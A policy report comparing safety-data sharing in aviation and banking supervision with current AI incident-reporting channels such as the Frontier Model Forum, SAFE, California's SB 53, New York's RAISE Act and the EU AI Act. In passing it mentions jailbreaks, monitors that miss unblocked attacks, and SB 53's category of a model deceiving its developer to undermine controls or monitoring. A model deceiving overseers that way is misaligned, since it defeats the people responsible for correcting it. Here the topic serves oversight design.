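The equipment partly explains this reassuring result. To avoid nuisance alerts, it issues no instruction to climb or change descent when a descending plane is below 900 feet. Helicopters on Route 4 crossed the runway 33 approach far below that height, so the indicator could not detect the danger there. ASIAS had found some risk near bridges further from the airport, where planes were higher. A milder type of alert, which warns of traffic but gives no instruction, works at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial planes using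 the airport didn't record it in their flight-data programmes.

The FAA's national monitoring combined all the traffic at each airport, which hid the risk of collisions between planes and helicopters. In the hospital example, combining reports from twelve oversight bodies revealed a fault because it affected all their hospitals, but the collision risk was greatest in one small area, so averaging diluted it. A network therefore needs to search for unusual local patterns as well as rises in the sector total.

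Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Airline employees filed 16,116 reports about Reagan National between February 2020 and October 2024, and only one in 190 described a close call between a plane and a helicopter. After the collision, analysts knew which words and which stretch of river to look for, but the search would not have been difficult beforehand. The FAA used an AI model to sort reports by theme, and several reports described evasive manoeuvres near runway 33.

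### Who could see which data

| Organisation | What it could see | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's air traffic organisation | Radar data, controllers' reports and ASIAS results, with limited access to airline pilots' reports and alerts | Did not use one of its radar systems to track close encounters |
| ASIAS | Airlines' reports and flight data, plus radar data on encounters | Did not actively monitor the radar encounters |
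| PSA Airlines | Its own reports and flight data, plus ASIAS comparisons that arrived three to six months late | Had no access to the FAA's radar data on encounters |
| US Army | Its own near-miss reports and public databases | Did not join ASIAS or request FAA data |

NASA's public database held 33 reports from 1988 to 2024 of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. In April 2024 a pilot reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter without a warning from air traffic control, and suggested better separation. Another public database, of near midair collisions, had stopped receiving new records in 2021 because of a software change.

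Helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had triggered collision-avoidance alerts in planes. The crew of a helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment gets no alert, and the FAA had no established process for telling operators. One operator changed its procedures after learning of such events, which suggests that notifying operators sooner could have reduced the risk even without a national analysis.

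The NTSB found that the FAA had no standard way to define or track close encounters. The databases were developed for different purposes. The FAA's definition of a near midair collision covers any approach within 500 feet and any event that a pilot considers a collision hazard. One radar tool calculates a risk score from the distance between aircraft and their closing speed. Another mainly helps the FAA judge how efficiently traffic flows. Each measure could serve its purpose without matching the others, so the lack of a common definition mattered most when someone tried to combine them.

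FAA staff also had to decide which encounters were dangerous, so a common distance threshold would not have been enough. The scoring tool flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers had reported close calls during the same period. An encounter could be dangerous even if everyone followed the rules, but the NTSB says reviewers concentrated on rule violations.

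### What the Army's records showed

The Army's near-miss system contained 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them near Reagan National. Pilots in the helicopter's brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision.

By contrast, FAA radar data for the 13 months up to 30 January 2025 showed 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision occurred, of which 260 (49%) exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Not all of these were Army flights, but military helicopters made about 79% of the flights on the area's helicopter routes. The Army had no programme to analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety. The Department of Defense required one, but an Army official told investigators that the department had declined to fund it.

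The Army's zero therefore reflected how little it was looking and was not evidence of safety. Until shortly before the collision, five battalions in the brigade shared one full-time safety manager, who could spend only half of the working week on flight safety. A process metric would not have revealed this either. In November 2024, two months before the collision, an Army inspection rated the battalion's safety management 94% compliant.

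### Why the warnings did not lead to action

In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided, controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. Members recalled no formal response, though one remembered hearing that the route had to stay because of security or the continuity of government.

The group later proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the 2025 collision would happen. It had identified them partly from the FAA's automated risk reports. The FAA's charting office rejected the idea because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement" and the chart's specification did not allow for them in the air.

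The FAA missed other chances to act. Its rules required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but it could not produce any record of them for the Washington chart. In 2022 it introduced a process for analysing patterns in risky encounters, then withdrew it for revision after three months. It had still not introduced the revised version nationwide when the NTSB completed its report in January 2026.

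The NTSB likewise listed the FAA's failures to review routes and data and to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause, and the lack of effective data sharing and analysis only as a contributing factor. Better sharing might have helped the Army correct its altitudes and given the controllers' proposals more support. But the FAA already had enough information to investigate the route and the power to change it, as it did six weeks after the collision when it removed the dangerous section from its charts.

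The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. The final report makes 33 recommendations to the FAA, including these and others on controllers' training and cockpit equipment. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that by September 2026 the NTSB had judged the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 unacceptable.

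### Which conditions carry over to AI

AI companies and their overseers could copy aviation's separation between the organisation that receives reports and the one that punishes violations, as well as its limits on protection. Under those limits, the system could protect an engineer who promptly reported an honest mistake in testing a model, but not a company that deliberately falsified its test results.

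Combining written reports with automatic records should also work for AI. AI systems can log failed tasks, blocked actions and hurried reversals of software updates, just as aircraft recorders log alerts. These logs would have gaps too. An AI monitor that records only the attacks it blocks would miss the ones it fails to block, much as an alert system that stops working below 900 feet misses events under that height.

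Other conditions are weaker in AI. A crash can make passengers nervous about flying with any airline, so each airline benefits when its rivals are safe. AI companies share this interest to some extent, because a serious incident could damage trust in AI or bring new rules for all of them. But a hospital whose scan-reading software fails may buy a competitor's, which gives the competitor less reason to share what it knows about preventing such failures.

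Aviation's voluntary reporting also depends on a mature regulator. A promise not to use a report in enforcement matters most to someone who faces a real risk of punishment. Pilots know that the FAA can suspend their licences and that radar may reveal a violation even if they do not report it. An AI developer with few binding duties would gain less from the same promise. The FAA can also require changes across the whole industry, whereas an AI network might find a fault that none of its members can correct.

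Aviation also has the advantage of physical units. Two agencies can measure the distance between aircraft in feet, but AI has no equivalent unit for how close a chatbot came to giving dangerous advice. Yet even with a common unit, the FAA's databases gave conflicting indications of the risk. AI overseers should therefore test any shared definition of a near miss by each applying it to the same sample of cases and checking whether their classifications agree.

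AI also changes much faster than the system that failed near Washington. The structure of the area's helicopter routes had barely changed since 1991, and the controllers' first proposal came more than 11 years before the collision. PSA could wait three to six months for its ASIAS comparisons and the route would still be the same, but an AI supplier might replace a faulty model in that time.

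## Compulsory data collection by supervisors: the experience of banking

Unlike airlines, which chose to share their safety data, large banks have to report data to their supervisors. Since the 2008 financial crisis, authorities in several countries have also combined some of this data to see which institutions depend on one another. Two later failures show the limits of this approach. When the investment firm Archegos defaulted in 2021, each of its lenders had seen only its own share of the firm's positions. Supervisors had known of serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank for more than a year before it failed in 2023.

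### What supervisors could not see before 2008

In the mid-2000s, large banks thought they had found a risk-free trade, which Hsu (2023) describes in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*. A bank would buy a top-rated security that paid, say, 0.25% a year, insure it against default for 0.15% and keep the remaining 0.10%.

Most of the insurance came from a few specialist companies. The trade hardly appeared in banks' reports to senior managers, because the insurance cancelled the risk of the security as long as the insurer could pay. Examiners at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where Hsu then worked, and analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared notes and drew up a table with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer. If eight banks had each bought $5 billion of cover from one insurer, for example, the column total would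 show that the insurer had promised to cover $40 billion.

When the crisis came, supervisors had no such table for the whole system. Each country's supervisors knew how much their own banks stood to lose if the investment bank Lehman Brothers or the insurer AIG failed, but they had to put the figures together in a hurry. Glasserman and Young (2015), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, recount that the US authorities had an incomplete picture of AIG's obligations when they rescued it. They also quote the official inquiry, which said that before Lehman's bankruptcy "there was no way to know who would be owed how much".

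### How one default causes another

Suppose bank A owes bank B 10 but has only 4. B owes bank C 10, and has 5 in other assets besides its claim on A. On its own books, B has assets of 15 against debts of 10, so it looks solvent. But A can pay only 4, which leaves B with 9. B defaults too, and C receives 9 instead of 10.

B would look healthy to an overseer who saw only its books. The overseer would also need A's books to predict B's default, and C's books to know whether the failures would stop at B. If C also owed 10 and held only 0.5 besides its claim on B, it would be the third bank to fail.

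Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out how to calculate such chains for any number of firms. In their model, each bank pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it pays out everything it has, in proportion to what it owes each creditor:

*pᵢ* = min(*dᵢ*, *xᵢ* + Σⱼ *πⱼᵢpⱼ*)

Here *pᵢ* is what bank *i* pays, *dᵢ* is what it owes, *xᵢ* is the value of its assets outside the banking system, and *πⱼᵢ* is the share of bank *j*'s debts owed to bank *i*. For B, the formula gives min(10, 5 + 4) = 9.

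The calculation is harder when banks owe one another in a circle, because each bank's payment depends on the others'. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one. *Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities* (Feinstein, Pang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four banks. Bank 1 has no outside assets and owes 9, including 7 to Bank 2. Bank 2 has assets of 11 on paper and also owes 9, including 3 to Bank 1. Bank 1's default causes Bank 2 to default, which reduces what Bank 1 receives and can pay. Bank 1 ends up paying 4.5 and Bank 2 pays 7.5.

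Knowing every bank's totals isn't enough to predict a chain of defaults. We can add two stronger banks, D and E, to the first example. D has 20 and owes 10. E is owed 10, has 15 in other assets and owes 10 to others.

| Who owes whom | B's assets after payment | E's assets after payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owes B, and D owes E | 9 | 25 | B defaults |
| A owes E, and D owes B | 15 | 19 | B and E both pay in full |

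Each bank has the same assets and debts in both rows. Only the links differ, and they decide whether A's default brings down B.

Economists at the New York Fed found the same problem in real data. Liberty Street Economics' *How Large Are Default Spillovers in the U.S. Financial System?* (2019) covers a network with about 85% of US financial assets. Without data on who owed whom, the economists could calculate only an upper limit on the extra losses that defaults might pass on. That limit peaked in early 2009 at 40% of the initial losses, but the true figure could have been anywhere between zero and the limit. For a group of firms in the third quarter of 2008, they also worked out the most and least dangerous sets of links that would fit the known totals, and found that losses in the least dangerous network were about a tenth of those in the most dangerous.

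Chains of default were only part of what went wrong in 2008. Demands for collateral brought AIG down, even though many of the assets it had guaranteed had not suffered losses large enough to require a payout. After Lehman failed, investors pulled out of money market funds, including some that had lent Lehman nothing. Glasserman and Young argue that such runs were more likely because nobody knew who owed whom, and so nobody could tell which institutions were safe.

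During one week in August 2007, many hedge funds suffered heavy losses because their algorithms followed similar strategies and sold the same shares. Even a perfect record of debts between those funds would not have revealed the danger.

### What governments built afterwards

After the crisis, governments set up several ways to combine information on banks.

| Arrangement | Who sends what to whom | Legal basis | Who may see the data |
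|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory colleges | Supervisors of the same cross-border bank exchange their assessments, led by the supervisor in its home country | Law within the EU, mostly non-binding agreements elsewhere | Members of the college |
| Scores for globally important banks | Large banks send figures to national supervisors, which pass them to the Basel Committee, the body that sets international banking standards | National rules based on the committee's standards | Supervisors, although large banks must publish the main figures |
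| International data hub | Banks report to their home supervisors, which send the data to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | National powers over banks and an agreement among supervisors | Designated staff at participating supervisors |
| Legal entity identifiers | Firms send their names, addresses and parent companies to approved issuers | Rules that require a code for many financial trades | Everyone |
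| US stress tests | Large banks send detailed data on their loans and investments to the Federal Reserve | The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | The Federal Reserve, which publishes each bank's results |
| US Financial Stability Oversight Council and Office of Financial Research | Regulators and, if necessary, financial companies send data to the office, which supports the council | The Dodd-Frank Act, which lets the office issue subpoenas | The council and its member agencies, under confidentiality rules |
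| European Systemic Risk Board | National and EU authorities send data to the board | An EU regulation of 2010 | The board, normally in a form that hides individual firms |

The score used to identify globally important banks estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do. Tissot and Bese Goksu explain in *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* that the Basel Committee examines the 75 largest banks on five equally weighted measures: size, links to other institutions, how hard the bank would be to replace, international activity and complexity. In simplified form, a bank with 2% of the group's total on every measure would score 200 points. Any bank with at least 130 points is listed as globally important and must hold extra capital. An oversight network could score AI suppliers in a similar way, using indicators like those the FSB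 has proposed for banks' dependence on AI.

A more basic problem is that a large bank can have thousands of subsidiaries, and two lenders may record the same subsidiary under different names. Legal entity identifiers solve this with a 20-character code that belongs to one entity, which a public database links to its parent companies. Supervisors can then add up what a whole group owes to banks.

Stress tests estimate whether a bank could survive a hypothetical recession. They have traditionally examined each bank's own losses, but Feinstein and colleagues cite research in which including contagion between banks changed which ones passed.

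The data hub is the closest thing in banking to a federated oversight network. Each supervisor stays responsible for its own banks but collects their figures on a shared template. The data cover debts between individual institutions and each bank's exposure to whole countries and sectors. According to the BIS, supervisors in the banks' home countries receive confidential reports. International bodies sometimes receive special reports with combined figures, only if all those supervisors agree.

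Before joining, the supervisors assessed one another's secrecy rules. They had reason to be careful because, as Tissot and Bese Goksu point out, the data can expose companies that no participating supervisor oversees. Two groups representing banks, the GFMA and the Institute of International Finance, asked for clear rules on confidentiality and on how the data would be used, and for a trial period before full reporting.

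The hub took years to build. The G20 group of large economies asked for better data in 2009, and the FSB (2013) announced that collection had begun in March 2013. The first phase covered what banks were owed. The FSB (2014) planned to add banks' largest sources of funding in 2015, and fuller balance sheets were to follow after 2017.

The hub's detailed data also cover only each bank's largest counterparties (the institutions and companies on the other side of its deals). The first reports listed the top 50. A company that ranked 51st at all 30 participating banks would not appear on any of these lists, even if it owed them a large amount in total.

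### Whether detection improved

The best evidence that pooling helped comes from the European debt crisis. When fears of a Greek default spread to other countries and their banks in 2011, supervisors were already sharing the counterparty reports that the hub later took over. Hsu calls those reports the only way for authorities to see the full pattern of exposures. Hsu was speaking at the hub's anniversary celebration and gave no example of a loss that the reports prevented, but supervisors at least had a combined picture that they had lacked in 2008.

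By 2023 the hub received data on 25 globally important banks, more than 80% of the total, and on five others. Outsiders can't check how often its reports revealed a danger that national supervisors had missed, because the reports are secret. Hsu thinks the main benefit comes from the discussions needed to produce and interpret them.

The evidence on supervisory colleges is weaker still, and no public study appears to have measured whether they detect problems sooner. Supervisors who share information may also fail to agree on a response, as happened with the bank Fortis before the reforms. Belgian and Dutch supervisors had long cooperated over Fortis, but when it neared collapse in 2008 they assessed its position differently, and their governments split the bank along national lines.

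Even with good data, researchers disagree about how much the links between banks add to losses. Glasserman and Young, in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, find that the expected extra losses are small unless banks differ greatly in size and are closely linked. Feinstein and colleagues tested how errors in the data on those links affect the results for European banks. They found that the same banks often defaulted, but the amounts creditors recovered could change substantially. They also note that supervisors rarely have complete data on who owes whom, partly because the law often restricts them to data relevant to their own country. Infrequent collection makes this worse, since banks can make their balance sheets look better just before a reporting date.

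### Archegos: each lender saw its own share

Archegos managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang. It placed large bets on a few companies' shares, mainly through swaps with several banks. Under these contracts, a bank paid Archegos if a share rose, and Archegos paid the bank if it fell. Archegos also had to deposit margin, a sum that protected the bank if Archegos couldn't pay.

In late March 2021 several of these shares fell sharply. According to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), Archegos told its lenders on a call on 25 March that it held positions worth $120 billion, 12 to 13 times its remaining capital of $9–10 billion. Credit Suisse's own Archegos portfolio had been worth about $21 billion earlier that month, roughly a sixth of the total. Archegos defaulted on 26 March. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, and The Trade's *Scathing report highlights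 internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse* reports that Nomura lost nearly $3 billion.

Each lender needed to know the others' positions because they would all have to sell the same shares at once. One of Credit Suisse's Archegos positions was more than 8% of a company's freely traded shares. If four other banks had each held as much, the five would have had to sell more than 40% of those shares together, at a much lower price than any of them expected.

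A supervisor could have discovered this with a table like the one for the specialist insurers, but only if it listed the full value of the positions, as the earlier table had listed the full amounts insured. In August 2020 Credit Suisse estimated its potential loss on Archegos at just under $530 million, while the positions were worth $9.5 billion at the start of September. A table of estimated losses would have made Archegos look about one-eighteenth as large.

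Credit Suisse could see that it was in danger without other banks' data. It estimated that it could lose $530 million on Archegos, more than 25 times the limit it had set. In 2019 it had agreed to cut the standard margin on new swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. Archegos disclosed that its five largest bets on rising prices were worth 175% of its capital in December 2020, and by February an analyst at the bank was worried that Archegos held the same positions elsewhere. Yet the bank paid $2.4 billion back to Archegos between 11 and 19 March.

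A review that Credit Suisse's board commissioned from a law firm concluded that the staff responsible "had all the information necessary to appreciate the magnitude and urgency" of the risks. This isn't a regulator's finding, but the board had little to gain from making the bank look worse than it was.

Pooled data might still have helped by changing the lenders' incentives. When risk managers at Credit Suisse suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". A supervisor with data from all the lenders could have pressed them to raise their margin requirements together, so that Archegos could not have moved to a lender that demanded less.

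### Silicon Valley Bank: supervisors knew but acted late

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies. Its parent company grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. The bank put much of the money into bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to take out another $100 billion the next day. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

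The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and found that the bank had 31 unresolved safety warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. Those warnings had led to action only slowly.

| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six warnings about liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals |
| May 2022 | Found serious weaknesses in its board, risk management and internal audit |
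| August 2022 | Lowered its overall rating, after considering a governance downgrade the previous autumn |
| December 2022 | Warned senior Federal Reserve officials that liquidity was its greatest exposure in a recession |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting an enforcement agreement when it failed |

The supervisors had delayed the downgrade because they thought they needed more evidence, particularly as an earlier team had recently rated the bank satisfactory. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2018 the Federal Reserve had also raised the threshold for its stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years. Between 2016 and 2022, its supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

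The number of warnings was a poor guide to what would make the bank fail. About half of the 31 concerned information technology, data or suppliers, and only seven dealt directly with liquidity or interest rates. Even after the six liquidity warnings, supervisors lowered the bank's liquidity rating only from "strong" to "satisfactory". The Federal Reserve had also rated its San Francisco branch's supervision of large banks "strong" for 2022. A network that relied on the count or these ratings would have missed the main danger.

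Combining SVB's data with other banks' data might have shown how many banks had similar losses on bonds. But the supervisors already had enough information to act on SVB, just as the FAA had enough to act on the helicopter route near Washington. In SVB's case, the organisation with the data also had the legal power to intervene.

### The US bodies in 2026

The Federal Reserve has since commissioned a second review of SVB. *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026) reported doubts about the review in June, although the investigator, Stephen Scott, promised to focus on "facts, not politics". *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026) announced the review's first results in September.

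EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reports that supervisors knew of Silicon Valley Bank's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed and did not act appropriately. The liquidity warnings of November 2021 came 16 months before the failure. The 2023 review also partly blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision, so who was at fault is still both a political and a technical question. The Federal Reserve is now restructuring its supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

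The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the treasury secretary chairs, has also changed direction. Congress gave it the power to place a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure could threaten the financial system. The council used this power on four companies, but by 2018 it had released three of them and a court had overturned its decision on the fourth. In a letter published with the council's annual report in December 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the council would focus more on economic growth and on whether regulation was too burdensome. The letter also announced a working group on AI.

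The Office of Financial Research has made more use of its power to compel data. In 2024 it adopted a rule requiring some financial companies to send it daily reports on a large short-term lending market that regulators had previously seen only in part.

The European Systemic Risk Board has less power than the US council. It can issue warnings and recommendations, but it can't give orders to banks or governments. Authorities that receive a recommendation must either follow it or explain why they haven't.

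### How AI compares with banking

Banks need a licence, and if a bank refuses to give its supervisor information, the supervisor can restrict its business or even close it. In most countries, a company needs no licence to train or sell an AI model. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose models, but most overseers elsewhere have no similar power over AI providers.

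Supervisors may be able to get some of the data from AI suppliers' customers instead. Archegos was not a bank, but the banks that lent to it were supervised and knew what they had lent. Regulators could similarly require hospitals and banks to report which AI systems they use, and so learn how widely each sector depends on an unregulated supplier. These reports wouldn't reveal faults that only the supplier could see.

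Bank supervisors also have a common unit, money. If bank A owes bank B 10, both should record 10, so a supervisor can check one bank's books against the other's. The common unit also lets supervisors compare a bank's losses with its capital, which is how the formula identifies the next bank to fail.

Time could similarly serve as a common unit for some AI failures. Suppose a cloud company has a 12-hour outage, a software supplier that relies on it has 4 hours of backup, and a hospital that uses the software can postpone reading its scans for 6 hours. The hospital would be without the software for 8 hours, 2 hours longer than it can wait. An overseer could trace outages through a whole sector this way. It could not do the same for harm from software that keeps running but gives wrong answers, because no single unit covers both a bleed missed on a scan and a wrongly refused loan.

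Records of which organisations depend on which others are incomplete in banking and much poorer in AI, partly because organisations may not know which model their software supplier uses. AI also has no widely used equivalent of the legal entity identifier. Such a code would need to identify a model's developer and version, and link the model to any earlier one it was built from. A network could then recognise that two products rely on the same model. The code would need updating more often than a bank's identifier, since suppliers can change models without renaming their products.

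A complete map would also be expensive. Among 1,000 organisations there are 999,000 possible one-way links. If each organisation reported only its ten most important AI suppliers, the network would receive at most 10,000 entries. However, it might miss a small supplier on which every organisation depended a little. The FSB acknowledged a similar trade-off between cost and detail in 2011, when designing the template for banks.

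Large banks already had teams who prepared reports for supervisors, but many organisations that use AI do not. An AI network could keep the cost down by starting with the largest suppliers and the organisations whose failure would do most harm, as the data hub did with about 30 banks.

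## How information about AI incidents and threats is shared today

AI has several separate channels for sharing information about incidents and threats, some voluntary and some compulsory, but none is as complete as aviation's ASIAS or the banks' data hub. Six large developers exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, and a wider group of technology companies has drafted an exchange called SAFE. Laws in California, New York and the EU require some developers to report their most serious incidents. Public databases also record incidents, but they rely heavily on press reports.

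The channels differ first in what goes into them.

| Channel | Status | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Operating since March 2025 | Six member companies | Model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | None |
| SAFE | Draft of August 2026 | Organisations that choose to take part | AI security incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses | None announced |
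| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
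| EU code of practice | Underlying duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Signatories that provide the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Main rules for high-risk systems deferred to December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
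| Public databases | Operating | Editors, media monitors and the public | Reported harms and, in some databases, near misses | None |

They also differ in who can learn from a report.

| Channel | Who may see a report | Permitted use | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Nine safety and security purposes | None |
| SAFE | The alliance running it, which would notify affected parties | Analysis, warnings and recommendations | None announced |
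| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other parts of government | No ban on enforcement use | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office, which may pass it to other government bodies | No ban on enforcement use | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities | Supervision under the Act | None required by the code |
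| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Supervision under the Act | None required by the 2026 amendment |
| Public databases | Everyone | Open | Running counts |

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information that they may share:

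- flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

The agreement limits what a recipient may do with shared data. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The list does not include warning regulators, customers or outside victims.

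The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity.

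Neither document says how many items members shared, how many fixes followed or whether all six companies contributed. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring how to share with governments. It says its legal arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

### The SAFE draft

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and their customers, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026, eight days after the alliance launched. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) names Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat as the lead drafters. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*, SAFE is meant to turn incidents and near misses into intelligence that other organisations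 can act on.

Organisations would send details in confidence. The alliance would analyse them, notify anyone affected and look for safeguards that keep failing across its membership. That last task is close to what a federated oversight network would do, although SAFE's members are companies, not oversight bodies. They include users of AI, such as Visa and Capital One, as well as suppliers, so the exchange might receive reports of the same fault from both suppliers and users.

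Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined when the draft came out. Without them, the exchange would depend on customers and victims to report problems with some of the most widely used models. Amazon and Microsoft take part in both the alliance and the Forum, but they could not simply pass information between them, because the Forum's nine purposes don't include supplying information to another exchange.

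SAFE also covers only security and the behaviour of AI agents, so the hospital software that starts missing more bleeds after an update would probably fall outside it.

### State laws in California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The legal text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

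- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

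A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth event can count when no harm has occurred, so the law doesn't cover most near misses.

The official reporting form has to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The section of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack doesn't require it to cover the model's version, the cause or the suppliers involved. The state could count incidents from such reports but might struggle to tell whether two of them had the same origin.

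The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual summary. The summary will contain anonymised, aggregated information about incidents the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. As CalMatters (2025) points out, it won't identify the models involved. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may also have to leave out details that would identify one of them. A total of zero could mean that nothing met the definition, that developers missed what happened or that they failed to report it. The zero in the Army's near-miss records for Reagan National Airport was similarly uninformative.

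New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one, rather than California's 15 days from discovery. The 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so developers can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion.

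Both states may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, but California's law does not require them, so California's annual totals could omit incidents that New York's included. New York will also charge large developers for the cost of running its office and publish a list of those registered. A network could at least use the list to see how many large developers the state's totals cover.

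### Incident duties in the EU

The EU AI Act sets separate incident-reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 73 covers the systems and Article 55 covers the models, according to the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025).

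Model providers can meet the Article 55 duty by following a voluntary code of practice, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code's deadlines depend on what happened:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
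| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

A network could get better data from these reports than from California's four fields, because the reports eventually have to include the chain of events, the underlying causes and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. But the first report can omit the causes and patterns, and companies have to report near misses only if they are connected to a serious incident. A company can also combine several similar incidents in one report, so a network that counted reports would undercount incidents, possibly when one fault was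 causing many of them.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

For high-risk systems, Sidhu and colleagues give Article 73's reporting deadlines as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it must now usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Exceptions include medical devices and critical infrastructure.

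The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a company with a representative in Ireland supplied a system that harmed people in Spain, this rule would require the office to tell the Irish authority but not the Spanish one.

The amendment also deferred the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The new timetable doesn't mention the reporting duty in Article 73. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* says that provisions without a later date applied from 2 August 2026, which seems to include this duty. But the rules that classify most systems as high-risk are among those deferred, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet.

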